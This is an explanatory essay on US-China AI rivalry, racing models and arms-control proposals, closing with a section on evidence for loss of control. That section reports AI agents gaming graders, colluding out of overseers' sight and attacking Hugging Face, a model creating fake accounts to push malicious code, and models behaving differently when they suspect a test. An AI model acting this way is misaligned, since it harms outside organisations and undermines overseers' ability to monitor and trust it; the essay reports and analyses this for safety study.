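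On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, September 2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) quotes an unnamed American official who calls distillation the main reason that Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American models, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers describe it as one factor among several.

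Security and commercial interest both favor the accusation, which supports a policy of denying knowledge to a rival and helps OpenAI and Anthropic protect their products. The agencies named only Chinese companies, although developers elsewhere also use distillation. That fits the rivalry explanation, but security agencies mostly look for foreign threats and would probably not have named an American company anyway.

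In a House report of 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two committees warned that American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, are easy to customise and perform well. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026), the report calls this a security risk that would take years to undo. It recommends keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

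Stigler would expect American developers to ask for a ban on cheap foreign competitors, and the companies that use the models would pay for it. Some of the danger is also less certain than it sounds, because a company can run an open-weight model on its own servers without sending any data to China. Hidden flaws and long-term dependence are more plausible concerns. But the chairs also want the United States to build its own open models, which would compete with the closed models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell, so the report does not seem to have been written for those companies.

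### Removing rules at home

Abiri argues that since 2022 the race with China has become the main argument against AI safety rules. He gives many examples of what he calls the Regulation Sacrifice. When Trump repealed President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, he called its safeguards "onerous" and a threat to American technological leadership. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to adopt European-style rules. OpenAI told the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Even Anthropic asked the government to find and remove barriers to deploying AI rapidly.

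The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) contains both sides of the rivalry account and presents AI as a race for global dominance. It tells agencies to look for regulations that hold AI back and suggests limiting AI funding for states with burdensome rules. It also calls for stronger chip controls and location checks on advanced chips. The plan still recommends some safety measures, including testing frontier models for national security risks and funding research into how models work and how to control them.

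Abiri thinks that the Regulation Sacrifice fails even if national security is the only goal. He says that it depends on three assumptions.

Supporters of deregulating to beat China assume that it will produce a lasting lead. Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, strengthens his point because it lets a rival copy some of a faster company's progress. But a lead of a few months might be decisive if AI systems begin to build their successors and progress speeds up sharply. Rhodium Group calls whether this will happen the fundamental question in the debate over chip controls, and Abiri's figures don't resolve it because they cover only past models.

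They also assume that safety rules slow innovation down. Abiri says that good rules often help by reducing uncertainty, and he credits environmental standards with creating the carmakers Tesla and BYD. This is his weakest argument, because the effect depends on the rule, and the EU's privacy law did hold back new apps. He would do better to say that a light law slows innovation only a little. Repealing SB 53, for example, would hardly make a large developer faster.

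Finally, supporters assume that being ahead makes a country safer even without safeguards. Abiri argues that deregulation would give enemies better propaganda tools, give more people the means to make biological weapons and encourage companies to release systems they cannot control. He is right that if an American model helps a terrorist make a pathogen, it can kill Americans whoever is winning the race. But American rules cannot prevent the same harm from a Chinese model. Someone who expects China to ignore these dangers could accept Abiri's account of them and still want to stay ahead.

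China's own rules weaken the case for deregulating American AI to compete with China. In July 2023 China dropped a plan to require licences for all generative AI services, which Abiri counts as a version of the same sacrifice. But it kept compulsory security assessments, algorithm filings and strict content rules. Chinese companies have stayed close to the frontier under these requirements, some of which are stricter than anything in SB 53.

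### Do officials act on the race or only talk about it?

Abiri shows that politicians and companies use the race with China as an argument, but not that it changes their decisions. A politician who opposes regulation in general will choose the most persuasive reason available. Companies were citing competition with China before frontier AI existed. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate testimony included the argument that breaking up Facebook would "strengthen Chinese companies".

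A government that thought the race with China important enough to give up safety rules should also be reluctant to sell China powerful chips. Yet in December 2025 Trump agreed to the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China and signed the executive order against state AI laws within a few days. Warren had accused Huang of lobbying for both policies, according to a statement from the Senate Banking Committee. Together, the two policies fit Nvidia's interests very well, but they fit rivalry only if one accepts that selling chips to China keeps it dependent.

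The administration did not stay consistent for long, as the remote-access rule shows. Officials disagreed about what rivalry required, and companies supported whichever side suited them. Rivalry therefore explains why nearly everyone in Washington talks about AI chips in terms of China, but who wins a particular dispute seems to depend on the balance of influence between people like Bessent and people like Huang.

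### What rivalry explains poorly

State transparency laws do not fit the rivalry account. California and New York passed theirs while the White House was warning that state rules would help China win. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they protect unreleased models from theft, which would make spying harder. But publishing safety plans and protecting whistleblowers do not slow Chinese companies. If rivalry had decided the matter, Congress would also have overridden these laws in 2025, but it twice refused to do so.

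Rivalry explains the EU's rules even less well. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before most politicians had heard of a race to AGI. Many of the Act's duties have nothing to do with frontier models, and they apply to American, Chinese and European companies alike. Competition may have had more influence on the EU since then. In April 2025 the Commission said it wanted Europe to become a global leader in AI. But when the EU postponed part of the Act the following year, it left unchanged the rules for the most capable models, which a government afraid of losing the race would have most reason to drop.

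## Are the United States and China racing to build superhuman AI?

American and Chinese companies compete hard in AI, and both governments want their country to lead. There is much less evidence that China's government is trying to build superintelligence before anyone else, which is what the race narrative implies. The clearest race to AGI is between American companies. But even if the narrative began as an exaggeration, it could become true, because a country that believes its rival is racing may start racing too.

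### What would make it a race?

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines a country as racing to AGI only if it makes its decisions about frontier AI mainly to get there before others. A country that wants its factories to use more AI isn't racing in this sense. A race also needs a finish line, which here is a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let whoever has it dominate the world.

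The case for racing usually depends on four beliefs:

- Someone could build AGI soon.
- A country that controls AGI while its competitors do not will gain a decisive advantage.
- It matters enormously which country that is.
- Another country is already racing or soon will be.

Someone can accept the first three and still doubt that China is racing.

### The case for winning

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He thought AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He expected AI systems to take over AI research soon afterwards, so that a lead of a few months could decide the outcome. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes his claim that the winner's military advantage would hold even against nuclear weapons. He argued that better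 sensors would improve missile defence, and that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.

Aschenbrenner also used safety as an argument for racing. In his view, a country with a comfortable lead could use some of it to work on alignment, which means making AI systems do what their developers intend. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it could promise China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits on the spread of superintelligence.

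Amodei's argument is similar but more cautious. In early 2025 he wrote that companies in democracies needed better models than China's and that a temporary lead might become a durable one. Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026) reports that in January 2026 he called China the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI, and said that AI-enabled authoritarianism "terrifies me". By September he was asking the industry to slow down, but he concluded that democracies can do so only by as much as they lead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his warning that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would take risks that American companies avoid. If those projects succeeded anyway, he argued, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

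That limit may be too tight for Amodei's own plan. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two for alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. If Chinese developers are only months behind, the current lead doesn't provide that much time. The United States would have to widen its lead or persuade China to slow down too, and Amodei wants it to try both.

Some of Aschenbrenner's forecast has held up well. Amodei reports that AI has advanced much faster since the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. Aschenbrenner's argument that a better model would lead to military domination is much weaker. Bauschard points out that drones need minerals, factories, engineers and trained units as well as AI, and that a country can lead in one kind of AI while trailing in another. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures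 could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, in which case winning the race would not disarm China.

### Who tells the story of the race?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy at Cambridge, calls the race narrative *The Most Dangerous Fiction* in the title of a 2025 paper. He writes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He thinks the real race is between American companies.

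Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes the claim that China is already racing to build superintelligence, but he does not call superintelligence itself a fiction. According to Amadori and colleagues, he finds it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) largely agree with him in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They note that much of the lobbying about the race comes from technology companies. Groups with inside information and a stake in competitive policies have exaggerated foreign threats before, though some of the people promoting this race probably believe in it. Chinese critics make the same point about Anthropic. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that the company competes with Chinese open-source models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War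 script*. These interests don't show that the claims about a race are false.

### What is China trying to do?

China's official plans for AI are ambitious but mostly concern its use. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 concentrates on spreading AI through industry, science and public services. A government can pursue both goals without trying to be the first to build superintelligence. But the plans don't rule out such an attempt, because a government might well keep one secret.

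Chinese companies have been more direct about pursuing AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has called it the company's primary objective, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has also named it as a goal. So Ó hÉigeartaigh's description of an American race is a little too narrow. But these statements closely resemble those of American executives, and a company's ambition is weak evidence of what its government wants.

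Spending suggests that China is behind and has not committed all the resources it could. In February 2025 Alibaba announced 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) for cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, while Microsoft planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in a single year. Alibaba has since said it will spend more, but American companies have also raised their budgets. Rhodium Group's forecasts of computing power, described earlier, also put the United States well ahead.

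China's response to the offer of better chips is more revealing, and suggests that it expects a long competition. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because China was trying to build its own, which he thought were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government that expected the race to end within two or three years should want every H200 it could get. Giving up computing power now to depend less on America later makes more sense in a longer race. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Chinese developers could also rent chips abroad until the November rule.

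China's safety rules also suggest that speed is not its top priority. A government that put speed first would be unlikely to keep the compulsory security assessments mentioned earlier, although many of them serve censorship. In September 2024, a Chinese standards committee also issued a framework that listed the possibility of AI escaping human control. The framework is guidance, not law, so it is better evidence that Chinese officials know about the danger than that they would slow down because of it.

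By late 2026 the best Chinese models were still behind the best American ones, probably by months rather than years. Supporters of the race narrative think this gap is small enough for China to overtake the United States. But one would also expect a small gap if Chinese companies were following cheaply, by learning from American models and published research. Many of these companies also give their models away, which would be strange for the Chinese government to allow if it thought those models would soon determine which country dominates the world. Rendall and colleagues note that neither country has yet imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

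This evidence better fits the view that China wants to be strong in AI and independent of American technology than the view that it is racing to build superintelligence. However, almost all of the evidence comes from public sources, and China could change course quickly. The H200 decision showed that the US government hasn't always acted as if it were in a race either.

### How can competition lower safety?

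Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built the best-known model of an AI race in *Racing to the precipice*, which the journal *AI & Society* published in 2016. Several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Three numbers describe each team:

- **Capability (c)** is how good the team is at building AI. The team cannot change it during the race.
- **Safety effort (s)** runs from 0, for no precautions, to 1, for complete precautions. The team chooses it.
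- **Hostility (e)**, which the paper calls enmity, runs from 0 to 1. At 0 the team does not mind who wins. At 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s. A team scores 1 if it wins and the AI is safe, 1 − e if a rival wins and the AI is safe, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it.

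Suppose two teams know each other's capability. The leader has 0.8, the follower has 0.6, and hostility is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety effort of 0.6, its speed is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The follower can beat that with a safety effort just under 0.4, which would give it an average score of almost 0.4. If it lets the leader win, its average score would be only 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. It will therefore cut its precautions and overtake the leader.

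The leader can foresee this, so it lowers its own safety effort to 0.4. The follower would now have to cut its safety effort below 0.2 to win. That would score no more than the 0.2 it gets by losing (0.5 × 0.4), so it has no reason to overtake. The leader stays ahead throughout and wins, but it has given up most of its precautions and the chance of disaster is 60%.

The same reasoning gives a general rule for two teams. If L is the leader's advantage in capability, the follower gains by overtaking whenever s − L is greater than (1 − e) × s. The safest choice that still keeps the leader in front is therefore

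s = L ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

| Leader's advantage | Hostility | Winner's safety effort | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |

Competition lowers safety whenever hostility is greater than the leader's advantage. In this model, Aschenbrenner is right that a bigger lead allows more caution, but a policy that widens the lead may also make the rival more hostile. If chip controls doubled the American lead from 0.1 to 0.2 and also doubled hostility from 0.4 to 0.8, the winner's safety effort would stay at 0.25.

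In the model, rivalry between American companies could also be more dangerous than rivalry with China. Two companies with a hostility of only 0.2 but a gap of 0.05 would end with a safety effort of 0.25, while two countries with a hostility of 0.6 and a gap of 0.3 would end with 0.5. These numbers are invented, but the gap between the leading American companies is plausibly smaller than the gap between them and their Chinese competitors.

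More teams make the race more dangerous. If nobody knows any team's capability, even their own, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, two completely hostile teams would each choose a safety effort of 0.5, and three would each choose one third. Greater differences in capability make the race safer, because a team gains less by skimping on safety. If capabilities ranged from 0 to 2, two such teams would take full precautions.

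Knowing each other's capabilities can also increase the danger. If the two completely hostile teams in the 0-to-1 case learned both capabilities before choosing their precautions, the average chance of disaster would rise from 50% to 67%, because teams that know they are close in capability cut their precautions to almost nothing. This is a problem for people who want AI companies to be more open, but the model leaves out the main benefit of openness, that rivals can check whether each is keeping an agreement.

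Several other assumptions drive these results:

- There is one winner, and it takes everything. If the loser can catch up by copying, coming second costs much less.
- Every bit of safety costs the same amount of speed. Some safety work makes AI more reliable and easier to sell, and so may cost little or nothing.
- Teams know exactly how dangerous their choices are. A team that underestimates the danger would cut more corners than the model predicts.
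- Nobody can regulate the teams, and they cannot make binding agreements.

The first assumption matters most, because competitors have much less reason to gamble without a decisive prize. The model describes what happens if competitors believe in such a prize, so it can't be used to establish whether a race exists.

### The arguments against racing

Supporters of racing tend to see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with payoffs of 3 each if neither country races and 2 each if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

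They think these payoffs leave out the dangers of racing, which threaten the winner too. They list five: a takeover by misaligned AGI, misuse of AGI by whoever controls it, a war to stop a rival from getting it, a series of disruptions that ends in social collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems. These dangers rest on fairly different assumptions, so someone who rejects one danger still has to deal with the others.

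Suppose, for illustration, that the dangers reduce the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2.5 and for racing together from 2 to 1. Each country now does best by matching what the other does. If p is the chance that the other country holds back, restraint is worth 3p on average and racing is worth 2.5p + (1 − p). Restraint is better when p is above two thirds, so the dispute about China's aims matters a great deal, as does anything that changes p. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but they think this certainty is implausible and that a country can influence what its rival does.

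*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October 2026, shares two authors with the earlier paper, so the two are not independent. It describes three dangers: the United States might lose the race, the race might cause a war, or everyone might lose control of the winning AI. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to improve safety, alone and with others, and to avoid provoking China into a race it has not clearly joined.

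They also answer Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead would make safety possible. His plan depends on China doing nothing while the United States gains a decisive advantage, although states have sometimes started wars to prevent such shifts in power. It also depends on the American government using its lead to improve safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence is aligned. An American monopoly could also help a dictator in the United States, a version of the danger Aschenbrenner fears from China.

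The usual reply is that if the United States holds back alone, it gives the lead to an authoritarian state. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei gives this as one of his reasons for rejecting a pause, and Anthropic's *2028* (2026) warns that governments may soon be able to use AI to repress citizens on an unprecedented scale. This is a strong argument against a long pause by American companies alone. If they stopped for three years, a competitor a few months behind would almost certainly pass them, and that competitor might not be more careful.

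The reply is much weaker against safety measures that would delay American developers by only a few weeks, because the United States would still be ahead. It also assumes that the AI would obey whichever country built it. Bauschard argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI could escape human control but treating it as an obedient weapon when he discusses China. The charge is partly unfair, because Amodei does say that Chinese projects would run alignment risks. Still, if an American company lost control of its model, having built it before China would do little to protect the United States.

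Beijing's reaction to Amodei shows how hard it is to combine pressure with cooperation. Stan reports that China's commerce ministry called his September essay proof that the United States wanted "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei is trying to slow China down and widen the American lead while admitting that pacing will eventually need China's help. Xiang describes the plan accurately. Its defenders would say that China has more reason to negotiate if it is behind, but China might conclude that it must catch up first.

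### What have governments agreed?

Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026 and agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. They also established a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The channel could stop one government from mistaking an AI system that has gone wrong for a deliberate attack. It doesn't commit either country to slow down or to let anyone inspect its models, so they could agree to it even if they were racing.

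*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reported that Xi said AI must develop under human control, and that Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity. Xi gives up little by favouring cooperation while China is behind, because common limits would hold back the leading country most. His words are therefore weak evidence of what China would do if it were ahead.

They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. President Biden and Xi had agreed more narrowly in 2024 that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on AI safety, but it is unclear what the guardrails are. Bessent said that the military agreement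 had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories must keep their lead. Washington had tightened its chip controls just before the meeting.

Other proposals go much further. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, want the United States and China to lead a coalition that would restrict large training runs and dangerous AI research. Because the two countries distrust each other, verification is central to the plan. Rendall and colleagues doubt that limits on computing power could work forever, since better methods may eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. They think joint research on safety might succeed even if stricter agreements fail.

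Britain is trying to start with something easier. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September that he would use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies to broker a global AI agreement, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November he called for a "Manchester Compact" based on the principle that people must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

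- AI does what people want, and they can step in when it goes wrong.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

None of these would directly limit how fast a country develops AI, which should make them easier for rivals to accept. Independent checks would probably be the hardest to agree on, because they could expose secrets to a competitor. Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December. Britain will also need to persuade Trump. He said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

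## What evidence is there that people could lose control of AI?

By December 2026 there was strong evidence that AI systems sometimes pursue a task in ways their developers have ruled out, and that a leading developer can fail to notice for days. There was no known case in which people tried to regain control and could not. The argument that this could happen one day has five steps:

1. AI systems become capable enough to do serious damage or to resist people who try to stop them.
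2. Training gives some of them goals that their developers did not intend.
3. They act on those goals in the real world.
4. The people responsible do not notice, or do not step in soon enough.
5. When people finally try to regain control, they fail.

All five steps have to happen, so anyone confident that one of them won't can reject the conclusion. But the steps are connected, because a more capable system is harder to supervise and harder to stop.

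### Are AI systems capable enough?

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had tested more than 30 advanced systems by the end of 2025 and found that they matched or beat human experts in a growing number of fields. The incidents of 2026 leave little doubt that AI can do serious damage, at least in hacking.

To resist people, a system would also have to plan over long periods, hide what it was doing and keep running on computers that its developer did not control. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), the same review found that models could deliberately underperform when told to, but found no evidence that they did so spontaneously or tried to copy themselves. Models have improved a great deal since the review, so this finding may be out of date.

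### How training can produce the wrong goals

Developers train a modern AI model partly by giving it tasks, scoring its attempts and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score is only a proxy for what they want, so a model can get a high score without doing the intended task, as the program in Clark's boat-racing story did. This is called reward gaming or reward hacking.

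Some simple arithmetic shows why training can encourage this. Suppose a model can honestly solve 60% of a set of programming problems and can produce a convincing fake for 90% of them. If the grader catches a share q of the fakes and gives them no points, honest work earns 0.6 on average and cheating earns

0.9 × (1 − q)

Cheating therefore scores higher on average unless the grader catches more than a third of the fakes. On an impossible problem, honest work scores zero, so cheating scores higher unless the grader catches every fake. Developers can change this by giving a detected fake a lower score than an honest failure, but they still have to detect the fakes.

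Today's models often cheat. UK AISI found attempts to cheat in all of its capability evaluations, and it treats its counts as minimums because its monitor may have missed some. In one case, the institute's setup error made a hacking test impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems, though it did no damage.

It is less clear what a model learns when its training rewards cheating. It might learn a trick that works only in certain tests, or it might learn a general tendency to pursue high scores by any available means. Only the general tendency would be the kind of unintended goal the argument depends on.

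### Why an AI might seek power or avoid being switched off

Money, computing power and access to other systems are useful for almost any goal, and a system that is switched off can achieve very few goals. Philosophers call this "instrumental convergence", because the same intermediate steps help with many different final goals. The argument that people could lose control of AI therefore doesn't depend on systems that hate people or value power for its own sake.

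Suppose a system can bring about four outcomes, one of which is its own shutdown. An observer who knows nothing about its goal should think each outcome equally likely to be the one it prefers, so the chance that it prefers to keep running is 75%. With a hundred outcomes, only one of which is shutdown, the chance rises to 99%. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved a more general version of this result in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*.

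The theorem applies to systems that pursue their goals perfectly, and it averages over a wide range of possible goals. Real models make mistakes, and developers do not pick goals at random. A company can, for example, train a model to stop when told to. The theorem therefore gives a reason to worry about what happens if training goes wrong in some arbitrary way, but it does not show how often that will happen.

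### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest incident so far took place in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at the company and then described the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

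OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents, each with its own hacking exercise and supposedly cut off from the others. OpenAI told each agent to attack one program using one particular flaw. But about 30% to 40% of the programs were impossible to break into that way, and agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and some got into its private databases and code.

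Most of the attackers were trying to find out how the test worked. The investigators used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the software that graded them, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 in shared infrastructure or login details. Only 21 mentioned helping other agents.

Within hours, the agents had found a general way to produce the right answers. But they believed that a grader would read their records and disqualify cheats, so instead of simply submitting the answers, hundreds of agents attacked a real company to get past that check. OpenAI was not using a grader of that kind.

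Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One agent refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it regarded this as manipulating a real person. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

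These results are good evidence for the second and third steps of the argument. The agents pursued an aim that OpenAI did not intend, often knew that it was unintended, and collected access to other systems along the way, as instrumental convergence predicts. The evidence about self-preservation is more mixed. Several agents agreed to end their own runs so that the others could learn something about the grading. This is consistent with the theory, which treats staying switched on only as a means to other ends, but it shows that agents do not always resist shutdown. The results also weaken the hope that AI agents will keep one another in check, since more than 90% of the agents using the message board at the height of the attack joined in.

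The investigation had serious limits. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed the questions and could remove confidential information from the report. The investigators could not run the unreleased model responsible for about 95% of the activity. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, to read most of the records. Its analysis often reflected the agents' point of view, so the published account may be too charitable to them. The agreed scope did not include whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

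### Were Anthropic's models reckless or deceptive?

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records. On 30 July it reported three incidents, among 141,006 test runs, in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. In September it added a fourth and published a much fuller assessment. By then it had scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

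All four incidents happened during hacking exercises with fictional targets. The instructions said that there was no internet access, but someone had configured the exercises wrongly and left the connection open. The models behaved quite differently from one another:

- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.
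- An unreleased research model broke into outside accounts but stopped once it realised that they were real. When Anthropic reran it from earlier points, it usually carried on, so its decision to stop may have been luck.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added signs that nobody had authorised the attack.

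The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has studied less closely.

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, mainly because the models kept writing that the internet they could reach was a simulation. It later decided that it had trusted these statements too much. When it reran Mythos 5 with clearer signs that the network was real, the model mentioned possible harm more often, but its behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that were shown the same evidence without the rest of the task were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue.

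Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless as well as biased. It found no attempt to conceal evidence, no coordination with other agents and no goal beyond the exercise. It searched its training process but could not find a single cause. The biased reasoning appeared during training but did not become more common as training went on, which counts against the simplest explanation, that training directly rewarded it.

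UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes a separate incident in the institute's July tests, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer did not accept the code, and the institute found no real-world harm. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the deception "a severe form of dishonesty".

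The institute reviewed 122 runs of the same exercise and found that agents took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations in ten. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of these ten, in 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the usual safeguards against hacking. It accepted that its own choices had partly made the behaviour possible.

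Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar but less pronounced results in models from other companies.

It matters a great deal to the larger argument whether a model is reckless or is hiding a lasting goal of its own. A reckless model does damage while trying to complete a task, and usually stops being dangerous when the task ends or someone cuts off its access. A model with a hidden goal might behave well until people could no longer stop it. The incidents of 2026 are evidence of recklessness and a willingness to deceive outsiders, but none revealed a hidden long-term goal. A reckless model could still cause a disaster if it controlled something important.

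### Are newer models safer?

Test results improved a lot during 2026. Anthropic put several models in a test environment that it had deliberately weakened and counted how often they used login details or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Claude Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). When Anthropic recreated elements of the earlier hacking incidents for its September assessment, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

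In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested for deliberate sabotage by giving four frontier models coding work inside a simulated AI company. They found no confirmed attempts to undermine safety research. In later UK AISI tests, neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously started any sabotage, but Mythos Preview continued existing sabotage about twice as often as Opus 4.6.

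These results are less reassuring because the models suspected they were being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in a British government test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that a system able to recognise tests may behave more safely during them than in real use.

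A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will pass every test it suspects, so a developer can't use those tests to tell it apart from a model that always behaves well. Running more tests helps little if the model suspects nearly all of them. If a developer runs 1,000 scenarios and the model is suspicious in 96% of them, only 40 show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. Even if it behaved perfectly in all 40, the true rate of bad behaviour in such situations could be as high as 7%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

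The model did not necessarily behave differently in all of the 96% of cases, since it may have considered the possibility that it was being tested and then ignored it. A better measure of influence comes from an Anthropic audit in which investigators examined signals inside the model as well as its output. Awareness of being tested shaped a significant choice in 43% of the records for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) reported these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and complained that Anthropic had not estimated how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

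Suspicion that a situation is a test can also make a model behave worse. Mythos 5 used its supposed belief that it was in a simulation to justify attacks it might have avoided if it had been certain the targets were real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model says that nothing is real. This makes failed tests more informative than passed ones. For example, newer models did better when investigators repeated the British exercise, but Anthropic and the institute disagree on whether this was due to better training or greater awareness of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

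### Could people step in and recover?

Oversight failed in July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know its agents were hacking Hugging Face. The company had already had a warning on 4 July, when heavy activity by agents caused an outage in some of its internal software, and an investigation followed. OpenAI replaced the software, which also erased an earlier message board that agents had set up, and let the tests restart on 7 July. Agents were communicating again within about a day.

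Anthropic's pre-release tests also failed to show that Mythos 5 could behave so badly. Some of its newer monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the worst incident too, because they treated the model's argument that everything was simulated as correct. The live safeguards on Anthropic's public Fable 5 model would have blocked all three incidents that the company studied in depth, but they were off because it was testing hacking ability.

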